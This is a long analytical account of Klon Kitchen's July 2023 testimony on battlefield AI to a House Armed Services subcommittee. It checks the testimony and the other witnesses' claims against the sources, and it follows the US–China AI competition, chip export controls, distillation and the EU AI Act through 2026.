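# Klon Kitchen's July 2023 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee on AI and the battlefield

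## The hearing, its witnesses and its press coverage

On 18 July 2023 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing titled "Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield". The three witnesses were Klon Kitchen, a national security specialist at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank; Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI; and Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot. Kitchen told the members that AI, and generative AI in particular, was a "national security lifeline" for the United States, and that it might restore an American advantage over China that he had recently doubted.

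Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative system trained on very large amounts of text. Wang told the members, in rough terms, that the algorithm finds patterns in large amounts of data and imitates them, so a model trained on years of human writing can write much as a person would.

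The Pentagon had already been using an older kind of AI for some years. Its best-known effort, Project Maven, began in 2017 and used software to pick out objects in drone footage that analysts would otherwise have had to find by eye. It later became the basis of a wider product, the Maven Smart System. In 2022 the Pentagon set up the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to lead its work on data and AI. By the time of the hearing, the CDAO had close to 700 AI projects to oversee, according to an estimate by Congress's auditors cited in C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023). The office still existed in May 2026, when its chief, Cameron Stanley, appeared before the same subcommittee. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) places it in the "Department of War", the department's new name.

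### Washington in mid-2023

Time wrote in its report on the hearing that ChatGPT's sudden spread had shown how slowly lawmakers were responding to AI, and members of Congress had since introduced a flurry of bills. Some had suggested creating a federal agency for AI.

The hearing also took place during a debate over whether to slow AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. All three witnesses in July wanted the United States to move faster, though Mahmoudian attached the most conditions.

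On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The subcommittee's chairman noted at the hearing that Japan and the Netherlands had since joined the policy. Officials and industry were still arguing over how strict the rules should be.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI in Defense Department operations on 19 April 2023, before the House hearing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists as witnesses Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation; Shyam Sankar of the software contractor Palantir; and Josh Lospinoso, a company co-founder. The House witnesses were a similar mix of think tank and contractor representatives.

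### How the hearing ran

The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation held the hearing. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was its senior minority member. The hearing's stated purpose, according to NTD's *House Armed Services Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2023), was to examine the barriers that keep the Pentagon from adopting AI "effectively and safely", the Pentagon's own role in adoption, and the risks that adversarial AI poses to the Pentagon.

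Wang and Mahmoudian discussed the barriers, but Kitchen mostly did not. His written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023), covers the American economy, technology rules in allied countries, foreign threats and the long-term difficulty of overseeing AI. It contains no proposals on how the Pentagon buys software or stores data.

The hearing ran from 9:00 to 10:31 a.m., according to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). Gallagher opened with what he called the subcommittee's three commandments: start on time, keep each member to five minutes, and use no acronyms or jargon. He wanted a discussion that an average American could follow, and told the witnesses not to assume that he understood the nuances. He then laid out three possibilities to explore, which were that AI might make war more destructive, that it might keep soldiers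 out of danger, and that the machines might pass beyond human control.

Each witness had five minutes for an opening statement, with Wang first, then Kitchen, then Mahmoudian. Ten of the subcommittee's seventeen members asked questions, and three of them asked more in a second round. The time limits cut some exchanges short. William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, had 14 seconds left when he asked for a yes or no on whether Russia had fallen far behind in AI, and Kitchen managed one sentence. The ban on jargon probably helped. When Wang began to talk about "AGI", Gallagher made him spell out the term (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the general ability of a human) and define it. For his last question, Gallagher asked each witness to explain to his 96-year-old grandmother why any of this mattered.

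The hearing's format left no time to ask witnesses where a figure or forecast came from, so it produced more assertions than arguments. The three written statements are usually a better source for the reasoning behind the claims.

### The witnesses and their interests

Kitchen had spent more than 15 years as an intelligence officer, working on counterterrorism, the spread of weapons, covert action and cyber operations, according to a press release from the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies (2023). Time calls him a former CIA officer. He then advised Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, on national security. In that job he worked on creating the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress charged with drafting a national strategy for cyberspace. He also worked on technology policy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, before he went to AEI.

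Besides his AEI post, Kitchen had been a managing director at Beacon for at least five months when he testified. Beacon announced on 2 February 2023 that he had "recently joined" to lead its Global Technology Policy Practice. Beacon sells advice on public policy, government procurement and geopolitical risk, and its staff profile, *Klon Kitchen*, describes him as helping technology leaders manage such risks. Gallagher introduced him only by his AEI title, and his written statement also lists only AEI. Beacon had already made the appointment public, but it named none of his clients in the release. There is no evidence here linking any of his recommendations to a particular company. However, his criticism of European technology rules suited large American technology firms, and companies in that industry are the sort of client his practice serves.

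Wang's interest was much more direct. He was 26, had dropped out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at 19, and had founded Scale AI in 2016. The company's workers label images, video and text so that AI models can learn from them. Time put the company's value at more than $7 billion and its workforce at more than 240,000 people, in countries including Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines.

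The Pentagon was an important customer of Scale. In 2022 its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center awarded the company a $249 million deal to develop machine-learning platforms. Scale listed the Army, the Air Force and the CDAO among its clients. It was preparing data for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle programme and had begun deploying Donovan, a product based on a large language model, with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. Donovan takes in reports, databases and imagery and lets an officer ask questions about them in ordinary language. The Cipher Brief's *Data is "Ammo in AI Warfare"*, an opinion column, repeats Scale's hypothetical example, in which a naval officer asks for unusual ship movements and then for satellite coverage of one suspicious vessel.

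Wang told the subcommittee that the Pentagon should label far more of its data and test its AI systems properly. Wang's company, Scale, sold data labelling and was building a platform for testing large language models. His advice may still have been sound, and the members knew about his commercial interest. Gallagher remarked to Wang that the Pentagon "is a customer of yours". Wang had also twice briefed the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher also chaired.

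The witness list has Mahmoudian under DataRobot, but she wrote in *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (2023) that she was testifying in her individual capacity and that her views were not those of any organisation. She was also a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, and co-chaired its working group on AI's future. Her background was in machine learning, and she had spent five years working on bias and responsible AI. When Keating asked her how to fix military procurement, she said that the military was not her field and answered from business experience.

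### What went into the record

At the end of the hearing, Gallagher entered three pieces into the record. The first was a May 2023 article by Jared Cohen, a former Google executive, on "geopolitical swing states", countries that don't fit neatly into the American or Chinese camp. Gallagher had used the idea earlier to ask which emerging AI powers the United States should court. The second was Wang's November 2022 essay, "The AI War and How to Win It". The third was "Why AI Will Save the World", by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, from which Gallagher read out a strategy towards China borrowed from Ronald Reagan: "we win and they lose". Nobody entered anything that argued for slowing down AI development. The printed record includes the essays by Wang and Andreessen, while Cohen's article is kept in the committee's files.

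Keating asked for suggestions on changing procurement for AI, and Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, asked for the core principles of a testing regime. Scale had the experience to answer both questions at length, but Wang's follow-up to each was one sentence promising to work with the committee. No member submitted written questions after the hearing, so the record contains nothing more on either point.

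One well-known quotation from the hearing is doubtful. C4ISRNET quoted Gallagher as saying, "in his opening statement", that "the United States must not 'pause'" if it wanted AI to serve good ends. Those words do not appear in the official transcript of that statement or in Gallagher's press release, which WisPolitics carried and which quotes other remarks from the opening.

The "pause" line most likely comes from a prepared text that Gallagher did not read out. Akin's *House Armed Services Committee Explores AI on the Battlefield* (2023), a law firm's summary, also credits him with aims that are missing from the transcript, such as examining the structural obstacles to AI in the military. C4ISRNET seems to have used written texts elsewhere in the same article. It reports that Mahmoudian told lawmakers long procurement cycles can leave the Pentagon with obsolete tools, a sentence that is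 in her written statement but not in her spoken testimony. The "pause" line may well represent Gallagher's view, but it is not safe to quote as something he said at the hearing.

### How the press reported it

Most reporters focused on Wang. Fox News (2023) quoted no other witness and named Kitchen only in a photo caption. C4ISRNET quoted both Wang and Mahmoudian, but it also named Kitchen only in a caption, for a photograph of him talking with Wang before the session. The Cipher Brief column is entirely about Wang and Scale and does not mention Kitchen. Time gave him one paragraph, which included the "lifeline" phrase. The Washington Times (2023) gave him two, on how AI would make America's enemies more efficient and on treating AI's risks as problems to manage. Only The New American's *U.S. Committee Examines Role of AI in Warfare* (2023) quoted his written statement at any length.

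The members had also paid more attention to Wang. Gallagher spent all of his first five minutes on him, and even began by asking him to respond to Kitchen's comparison of the United States and China. Wang also gave reporters more to write about. He was a young billionaire with a large Pentagon contract, and he offered stark figures on Chinese spending and the phrase "data is actually the ammunition in an AI war".

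This emphasis made it harder to learn what Kitchen thought. The headline of CBN News' *AI Warfare* attributed to experts the view that China's advantage threatens American influence. But Kitchen had said that generative AI might be moving the competition back in America's favour, and Wang saw American advantages in talent and chips. CBN's only quotation from Kitchen comes from his answer to the question about Gallagher's grandmother. The C4ISRNET article attributes its complaint about procurement to "experts", below a photograph of Kitchen. He did not make that argument in his written statement or at the hearing, though readers could easily credit him with it.

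Gizmodo's *DoD Partners Call for Central Database for Training Military AI* covered Kitchen at greater length, in three paragraphs, but slightly misrepresented him. It quotes him as saying that the Chinese government's oppression and censorship "will compromise much of the data it collects". In both the written and spoken versions, Kitchen began that sentence with "It is my hope", which Gizmodo left out, so his hope reads as a forecast.

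None of these outlets criticised Kitchen's testimony directly. At the hearing, the closest thing to a challenge came from Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, who worried about Chinese students learning AI at American universities. Kitchen replied that most of these students stay in the West and strengthen it, and that the personal data Americans give away through apps such as TikTok was the larger danger. McCormick said he was still worried.

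Gizmodo fairly criticized the hearing for having no meaningful discussion of whether the military should keep investing in AI weapons at all. Mahmoudian told Gaetz that humans must make the decisions when lethal force is involved. Kitchen's written statement lists lethal autonomy (weapons that choose and attack targets without direct human control) as perhaps the most contentious of AI's long-term problems, but no member asked him about it.

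## Kitchen's case: the advantage over China, economic growth and allied rules

Kitchen called generative AI a lifeline because he thought it could put the United States back ahead of China and make the country rich enough to afford a stronger military. He also worried that European regulation would make it harder for allied forces to work together.

### The scorecard

Kitchen assessed the competition with China in three areas: algorithms (the computer science behind the models), training data, and hardware, chiefly advanced chips. He explained how he would have rated each a year earlier and why he was now reconsidering.

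| | Kitchen's rating for mid-2022 | Why he was reconsidering in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | United States ahead | Americans dominated the science behind generative AI, and the country still attracted the best talent |
| Data | China ahead | Many new models drew on the open internet, and synthetic data might make up for some of what China collects |
| Hardware | "Jump ball" | Export controls were limiting China's access to advanced chips |

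This was not a forecast of victory. Kitchen said only that the country had an opportunity to surge ahead if it acted deliberately.

Kitchen's reasoning on hardware has a gap. In his written statement, he said he had called hardware a jump ball because the United States designs the best chips but other firms make most of them "deep within China's sphere of influence", presumably meaning Taiwan. Export controls make it harder for China to get chips but don't protect America's own supply, which was his original worry. He seems to have known this, because he later told Gallagher that many key points in the technology supply chain were still within China's reach.

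The scorecard also leaves out electricity, which data centres need in large amounts. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes it as China's strength. Kitchen wrote about the subject nine months after his testimony, in an April 2024 article titled "Feeding the Beast: AI's Energy Demand May Double by 2026", according to a list of his publications kept by George Mason University, where he was a visiting fellow.

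### How far Chinese models trail

The American lead in algorithms, which looked like the country's safest advantage in 2023, has shrunk a lot since then. On Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the gap between the top American and Chinese models fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%, according to Stanford figures quoted in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026). Votes on everyday questions may hide differences on harder work, so estimates of the lead in months are a useful check. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap fell from 12–14 months to two or three. In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek put it at about three to six months, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that relays press reports.

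China leads outright in open models, which anyone can download and run. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that American companies used to lead in these too. Now even large American firms use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to a company such as OpenAI. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reportedly beat closed rivals on a major coding test, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*.

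Kitchen gave one reason to expect this when Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked him at the hearing how AI weapons might spread. Kitchen replied that private companies were developing the technology for commercial use, much of it openly, which made for "instant proliferation". He thought countries would differ in how they applied it. If he was right, a lead in algorithms was unlikely to last long.

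Much of China's progress may also depend on American models. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. The developer doesn't need access to the strong model's code. In March 2023, four months before the hearing, Stanford researchers used this method to produce a capable small model for about $600.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and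 Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

The accusation does not show how much distillation helped. The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if they lost all access to American outputs, which would make distillation worth roughly three to six months. This is an internal guess, but they are well placed to make it. They have not lost access yet. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much harder in September, and Chinese developers then turned to Google's models, according to The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

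In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States. Kitchen's scorecard does not make this distinction. It treats algorithms as something a country has and does not cover how well the country can keep them.

Kitchen's other reason for optimism was talent. But when Keating asked whether the United States should lower its immigration barriers, Kitchen said only that immigration policy was outside his expertise and that keeping access to global talent was essential. He assured McCormick that most Chinese students stay in the West, relying on work from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. As he described it, that work covered research students, while McCormick was asking about foreign students in general.

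### Data, synthetic data and TikTok

Kitchen's written statement cites only the open internet as a factor that blunts China's data advantage. In his spoken testimony, he added "the promise of synthetic data", meaning training data that a model generates.

Khanna asked which kind of data the armed forces needed. Kitchen conceded that his point was "in one sense aspirational" and that he suspected the technology was "not there yet". He expected synthetic data to help the wider economy but only to supplement military uses. He agreed with Wang that carefully prepared military data would matter most for anything tactical. So even if his view of the data competition was right, it applied mainly to civilian AI.

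Synthetic data, which Kitchen hoped would weaken China's position, did prove useful, but it has also helped Chinese developers catch up. The answers that a developer collects for distillation are themselves synthetic data. A Chinese company can use an American model to write and label its training examples, which spares it some of the work of gathering its own.

The narrowing gap suggests that censorship and repression have not held China's AI back much, though Kitchen hoped they would spoil its data. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of censorship, so Chinese models might still be better without it.

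Kitchen warned McCormick that Chinese buyers could get Americans' personal data from commercial data stores, and that Chinese law made "every bit and byte" from TikTok accessible to the Communist Party. This is hard to reconcile with what he told Khanna a few minutes later. If military uses depend on military data, then data on what Americans watch mainly threatens privacy and helps spies, and would do little for Chinese military AI.

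Congress acted on both complaints in April 2024. It barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, and it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban. In January 2026 a joint venture took over that business, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

### Chips and cloud computing

The American advantage is now clearest in hardware. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as the American company Nvidia. Huawei's chips are weaker, it makes fewer of them, and it is short of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of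 Nvidia's.

In November 2026 Epoch compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Its researchers used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Horinger could use, and sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that its capacity is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is probably among the largest AI data centres in China, but a comparison of two sites does not measure the gap between the two countries.

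Kitchen expected the government to tighten chip controls step by step. When Gallagher asked about loopholes that still let China buy the second-most-advanced chips, Kitchen called the October 2022 rules a "first tranche" and expressed "high confidence" that government and industry would find the right way forward. Wang was more concerned, and pointed to reports that ByteDance and other Chinese companies had already bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips in 2023.

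The government did tighten the rules, but later loosened some of them. President Trump agreed in 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, and in January 2026 the government began to consider export applications case by case. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. Actual sales seem to have been far smaller. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and said in November that it had stopped shipping them. Nvidia did not explain why, or say whether the halt was permanent.

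Kitchen's one specific proposal on hardware was that "limiting Chinese cloud services would be an excellent next step". He probably meant limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent American computing power, since he was discussing how to keep advanced chips from China, though the phrase could also mean restricting Chinese cloud providers. Renting got around the export controls, which covered shipping a chip to China but not using it from China over the internet.

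The government took more than three years to close this gap. In June, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) still called for oversight of cloud computing. In November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced a rule to align remote access with the limits on shipments. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Sellers also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get the licences.

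Early reports suggest that Kitchen had picked an important target. Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, according to Parekh, and used those chips to train Kimi K3. The company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kitchen returned to the subject in a July 2024 article titled "The US Must Secure Its Supremacy Against China in AI and Cloud Computing".

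Critics conclude from the shrinking gap between models that the chip controls failed. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of tighter restrictions produced no lasting lead, and that trying to deny China chips may even have helped it catch up. But for most of that period Chinese companies could get around the controls, including by smuggling, renting and distillation. Nobody knows how close they would be without those workarounds, or if they had been free to buy any chip they liked. Still, a large advantage in hardware did not produce a similar advantage in models, and Kitchen did not indicate in his scorecard that this could happen.

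### Paying for a stronger military

Kitchen argued that the United States had underfunded its military for years. He said the war in Ukraine had exposed the problem, because American arms makers were struggling to keep up with demand. He argued that generative AI could bring enough economic growth to fix this. He cited a June 2023 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that generative AI could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, and about twice as much if companies also built it into the software they already use.

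That figure is for the whole world, and it is an estimate of potential. Kitchen did not work out how much of it might reach the Pentagon. As a rough illustration, suppose that the United States gets a quarter of the gain, which is about its share of the world economy, and that the federal government collects 17% of that in tax, about what it takes from the economy as a whole:

- Low estimate: $2.6 trillion × 0.25 × 0.17 = about $110 billion a year
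- High estimate: $4.4 trillion × 0.25 × 0.17 = about $190 billion a year

The new revenue would be large relative to the Pentagon's $842 billion request for 2024 if Congress spent all of it on defence, but Congress could instead use it for tax cuts, pensions, health care or a smaller deficit. Defence received about 13% of federal spending in 2023. The same share of the new revenue would be roughly $14 billion to $25 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of the Pentagon's request.

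The tax assumption may also be too high. Kitchen also quoted McKinsey's finding that generative AI and other technologies could automate activities that take up 60–70% of employees' time. Most federal revenue comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls. If automation moved income from wages to company profits, the government might collect less than 17% of the gain.

Three of the four notes in Kitchen's written statement cite the McKinsey report, and the fourth cites a TechCrunch article about European regulation. He gave no source for the scorecard or for the claim that growth would lead to a better-funded military.

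### Allied rules

Private companies, not governments, build most AI, and they sell it in many countries. Kitchen reasoned that if allied governments regulate AI in incompatible ways, these companies will struggle to offer the same systems everywhere, and allied forces will then find it harder to share information and fight together. He told Gallagher that military interoperability would depend on "regulatory interoperability", meaning technology rules compatible enough for companies and armed forces to work across borders.

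Kitchen mainly criticized the European Union, which was then drafting its AI Act. He called the draft overly prescriptive and said compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. He also objected to European proposals to keep data within the EU. At the hearing he went further, saying the EU seemed to have decided that it could build its own technology industry only by constraining America's, and at times by decoupling from it.

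The EU gave other reasons for the Act. It wanted to protect people from harm when AI helps decide, for instance, who gets a job or a loan, and to give companies one set of rules instead of 27. Kitchen acknowledged the aim of ethical and responsible use but thought the Act pursued it badly.

In June 2023, more than 150 European companies signed the public letter covered in the TechCrunch article. It warned that the draft Act could drive innovative firms and investors abroad. The signatories had an interest in lighter rules, but they were not American technology companies protecting their market. The letter supports Kitchen's claim that the Act could hurt business, but not his claim about military cooperation.

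That second claim is much weaker. The European Commission's 2021 draft excluded AI systems made or used exclusively for military purposes, and the final law also exempts military, defence and national security uses. Kitchen could plausibly answer that armed forces buy a lot of commercial technology, so civilian rules still affect what they can buy, but he named no joint operation or weapons programme that European rules had held up. NATO forces have also worked together for decades under different civilian laws, partly by agreeing on separate military standards. Kitchen said that the AI Act and other European rules were "already" harming American companies, but the Act was still a draft and could have affected companies only through their expectations of it.

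The Act became law in 2024, with its requirements due to take effect in stages. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems, which Kitchen had singled out, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The proposal gives some support to his complaint that the rules were too burdensome.

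## Wang and Mahmoudian's case: military data, spending and procurement

Wang thought the Pentagon was throwing away the data that military AI would need, and Mahmoudian thought it bought software too slowly for a technology that changes so fast. Kitchen, the third witness, made no proposal on how the Pentagon should buy AI. The closest he came was telling Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, that Congress should manage problems like this rather than try to solve them, because waiting for a perfect answer would waste the opportunity.

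### Wang's five points

Wang called his plan "AI Overmatch". He wanted the government to spend more on AI and the Pentagon to collect and label its data, test its AI systems and train its workforce. He also asked Congress to fund new "pathfinder projects", each applying AI to one defined military problem, as Project Maven had done.

Scale had a stake in training as well as in labelling and testing. Wang told the members that its AI centre in St. Louis had created more than 300 jobs, from entry-level labellers to engineers with advanced degrees.

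Wang said no new pathfinder project had begun in the six years since Maven. The Pentagon already had hundreds of AI projects, so his claim is true only if a pathfinder is bigger and better funded than most of them. Wang told Ryan that AI needed to spread across the whole department instead of staying within "a few innovative cells".

### How military data gets lost

Matt Gaetz asked how the Pentagon could use the data it was wasting. Wang said that much of what military equipment records goes onto hard drives, and that somebody then either records over the data or puts the drive in a closet, where nobody looks at it again.

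Wang wanted every service and programme to send its data to one central repository, which Congress had already told the CDAO to set up. Staff would label the data, for example by marking each vehicle in drone footage. He told Ro Khanna that commercial models had been trained on almost no military data and would do poorly on military problems without it.

Gaetz saw that this would be difficult because a unit collects data for its own mission, and keeping it for someone else's later use is extra work. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked Wang what one thing he would change if he could. He chose the repository, followed by plans to fill it and label its contents, and warned that the work would take years. Slotkin had also asked whether the United States and its closest intelligence allies had any arrangement for sharing data when they did not share a platform, but no witness addressed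 this.

Ryan doubted that a new office could fix the problem from the top. Wang agreed that it would also take effort from below, because the person holding a full hard drive has to understand why its data is worth keeping.

Wang repeatedly said that the Pentagon generates more than 22 terabytes of data a day. He said this could give the United States an "insurmountable advantage" and was "orders of magnitude" more than the Chinese military produces, though he gave no figure for China. His written statement cites Defense News' *Pentagon tech advisers target how the military digests data* (2017), which attributes the number to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and presents it as the total for the whole Pentagon. But according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), the official record of the same event, Shanahan was talking only about the Air Force's intelligence and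 surveillance operations.

So the number was six years old and covered one part of one service. The true total in 2023 was probably much higher, so the mistake doesn't weaken Wang's claim that the Pentagon has plenty of data, but it does make the number useless for a comparison with China. Volume is also a poor guide to value. Defense News pointed out that Facebook was handling more than 500 terabytes a day in 2012. Shanahan had described the 22 terabytes as a problem because analysts could not keep up with it. He proposed to start with video from small drones and deliver something useful within a year, a plan that closely matches Project Maven, which began that same year.

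Wang's argument about wasted data has support from outside Scale, as Pentagon officials and outside advisers said much the same in 2017. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, complained that the department saw no further purpose for data once a fight was over. J. Michael McQuade, a member of the Defense Innovation Board, said that nobody can tell in advance which data will be valuable, and that whatever the department fails to collect is gone for good. McQuade's point is the best reason to keep the drives, but a weaker reason to pay for labelling, which can wait until somebody has a use for the data.

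At the 2017 meeting, board members also raised objections that nobody raised in 2023. Two worried that a central store would give an enemy one place to steal from or destroy. Another member, Milo Medin, replied that scattered data is harder to protect, since a central system can control who gets access and log what they do. Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman, said the aim was to reduce thousands of data centres to hundreds, not to build one massive repository.

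Bess Dopkeen, a Pentagon cost analyst, said that offices fight data collection because it invites oversight and they may lose money or influence. Wang mostly described a lack of understanding, which training could fix. If Dopkeen was right, many offices withheld their data because they understood its value. William McRaven, a retired admiral, had a different doubt. He recalled that software in Iraq and Afghanistan was supposed to predict where the next roadside bomb would be but never worked, while talking to village elders did.

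### The spending figures

Wang argued for more investment by comparing the United States with China. Speakers at the hearing said China was spending "three times" or "ten times" as much as the United States, but they did not always mean the same thing. The table gives the figures behind those claims, and its last row adds American spending that Wang left out.

| What is compared | China | United States | China relative to the US |
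|---|---|---|---|
| AI spending behind the "three times" claim | $14.75 billion (projected) | $5.5 billion (federal request) | 2.7 times |
| Military AI spending, 2020 | $1.6–2.7 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion | About twice |
| The same, as a share of the military budget | 0.9–1.5% of $178 billion | 0.12–0.19% of $693 billion | About eight times |
| Military AI, with US spending on unmanned and autonomous systems added | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion | About 0.6 times |

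The "three times" claim compares what appears to be an estimate for China's whole AI market with an American figure that covers only the federal government. When Rich McCormick raised private investment at the hearing, Wang agreed that it was enormous but said the gap lay in military AI, where "China is investing 3X more". That was a slip, since his own military figures show China investing about twice as much.

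The "ten times" figure rounds up a comparison by share of budget, which comes to about eight times. DefenseScoop correctly reported it as a share, but Slotkin treated it as an amount when she said that China was investing at least three times, and in some cases ten times, as much as the United States.

The military figures match those in a study from Georgetown University. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 18,354 public equipment contracts that the Chinese military and state-owned arms companies awarded between April and November 2020. They searched for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", removed the false matches and found 343 contracts for AI or autonomy, or 1.9% of the total. China's military spends about $86 billion a year on equipment, and 1.9% of that is roughly $1.6 billion.

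This method assumes that AI's share of the money is the same as its share of the contracts. The AI contracts with a published price averaged only $240,000, and the biggest programmes are probably secret, so Fedasiuk and colleagues treat $1.6 billion as a minimum. The $2.7 billion comes from an earlier study, which used other sources to estimate that China spent at most that much on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". So the two ends of the range measure different things in different years.

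Wang also left out some American spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues put the Pentagon's AI budget at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion but list another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. About a third of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so it seems fairer to include that money, although some of it surely paid for drones with little AI in them. Wang used Fedasiuk and colleagues' numbers but told Congress something quite different from their conclusion, which was that Chinese military spending on AI is "likely on par" with America's. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published the study, gives the same conclusion in its summary.

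The budget shares are also uncertain because China's published military budget omits several large categories of spending. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a research laboratory, estimates the 2020 total at about $500 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese costs. Against that total, China's AI share would be only about three times America's. This comparison is imperfect too, because nobody has adjusted the AI spending for lower Chinese costs.

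Wang's account of the history of facial recognition was a better argument for public investment. He told the members that Americans invented the original techniques, but that the Chinese government paid companies to build surveillance systems and Chinese teams came to dominate international computer vision competitions. A government that buys a lot of one kind of AI can build an industry around it. Wang's figures could not show whether the Pentagon was spending enough on the right things, which is a more useful question than how its total compared with China's.

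Stanley, the CDAO's chief, made a similar comparison before the same subcommittee in May 2026. He cited estimates that the Chinese state had put $150 billion to $300 billion into energy and computing for AI over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated U.S. federal investment. But he also wrote that American companies spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone, and he concluded that the Pentagon should use what private companies build rather than try to outspend them.

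### Buying AI faster

Mahmoudian argued that slow procurement is especially harmful for AI because a model learns from data collected at a certain time. If the world changes while officials are still negotiating the contract, the model may need retraining before anyone uses it. A system trained to recognise last year's enemy vehicles, for example, may miss newer ones. She wanted faster procurement, but with a proper evaluation of each tool.

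William Keating asked whether Congress could create special purchasing rules for AI. Mahmoudian replied that companies also make a supplier prove that its product works before they buy it, and that this often takes a long time. She said a standard procedure would speed up these evaluations, but she offered no draft rule. Wang told Slotkin that testing should be a standard part of procurement for every AI system. That could easily slow purchases if each office invented its own tests, and a standard procedure would help with this.

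Wang was happier with the existing procurement system than the coverage suggested. He told Keating that there had been "immense strides" in fast procurement, citing Tradewinds, the CDAO's online marketplace for AI contracts, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the armed forces buy from commercial technology companies. He wanted the Pentagon to "double down" on both. He also told Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican, that language models could speed up procurement by matching the many requirements that military offices write with existing products. Scale was doing some of this work for the Pentagon.

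The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had reported a more basic problem in June 2023. According to C4ISRNET, the GAO found that the Pentagon had no comprehensive guidance for buying AI, and warned that without it each service might buy AI without dealing consistently with the technology's particular difficulties. Faster contracting doesn't solve this, because an office that doesn't know what to ask of an AI supplier can still make mistakes, only sooner. Mahmoudian's standard evaluations came closer to addressing this problem than Wang's faster channels did.

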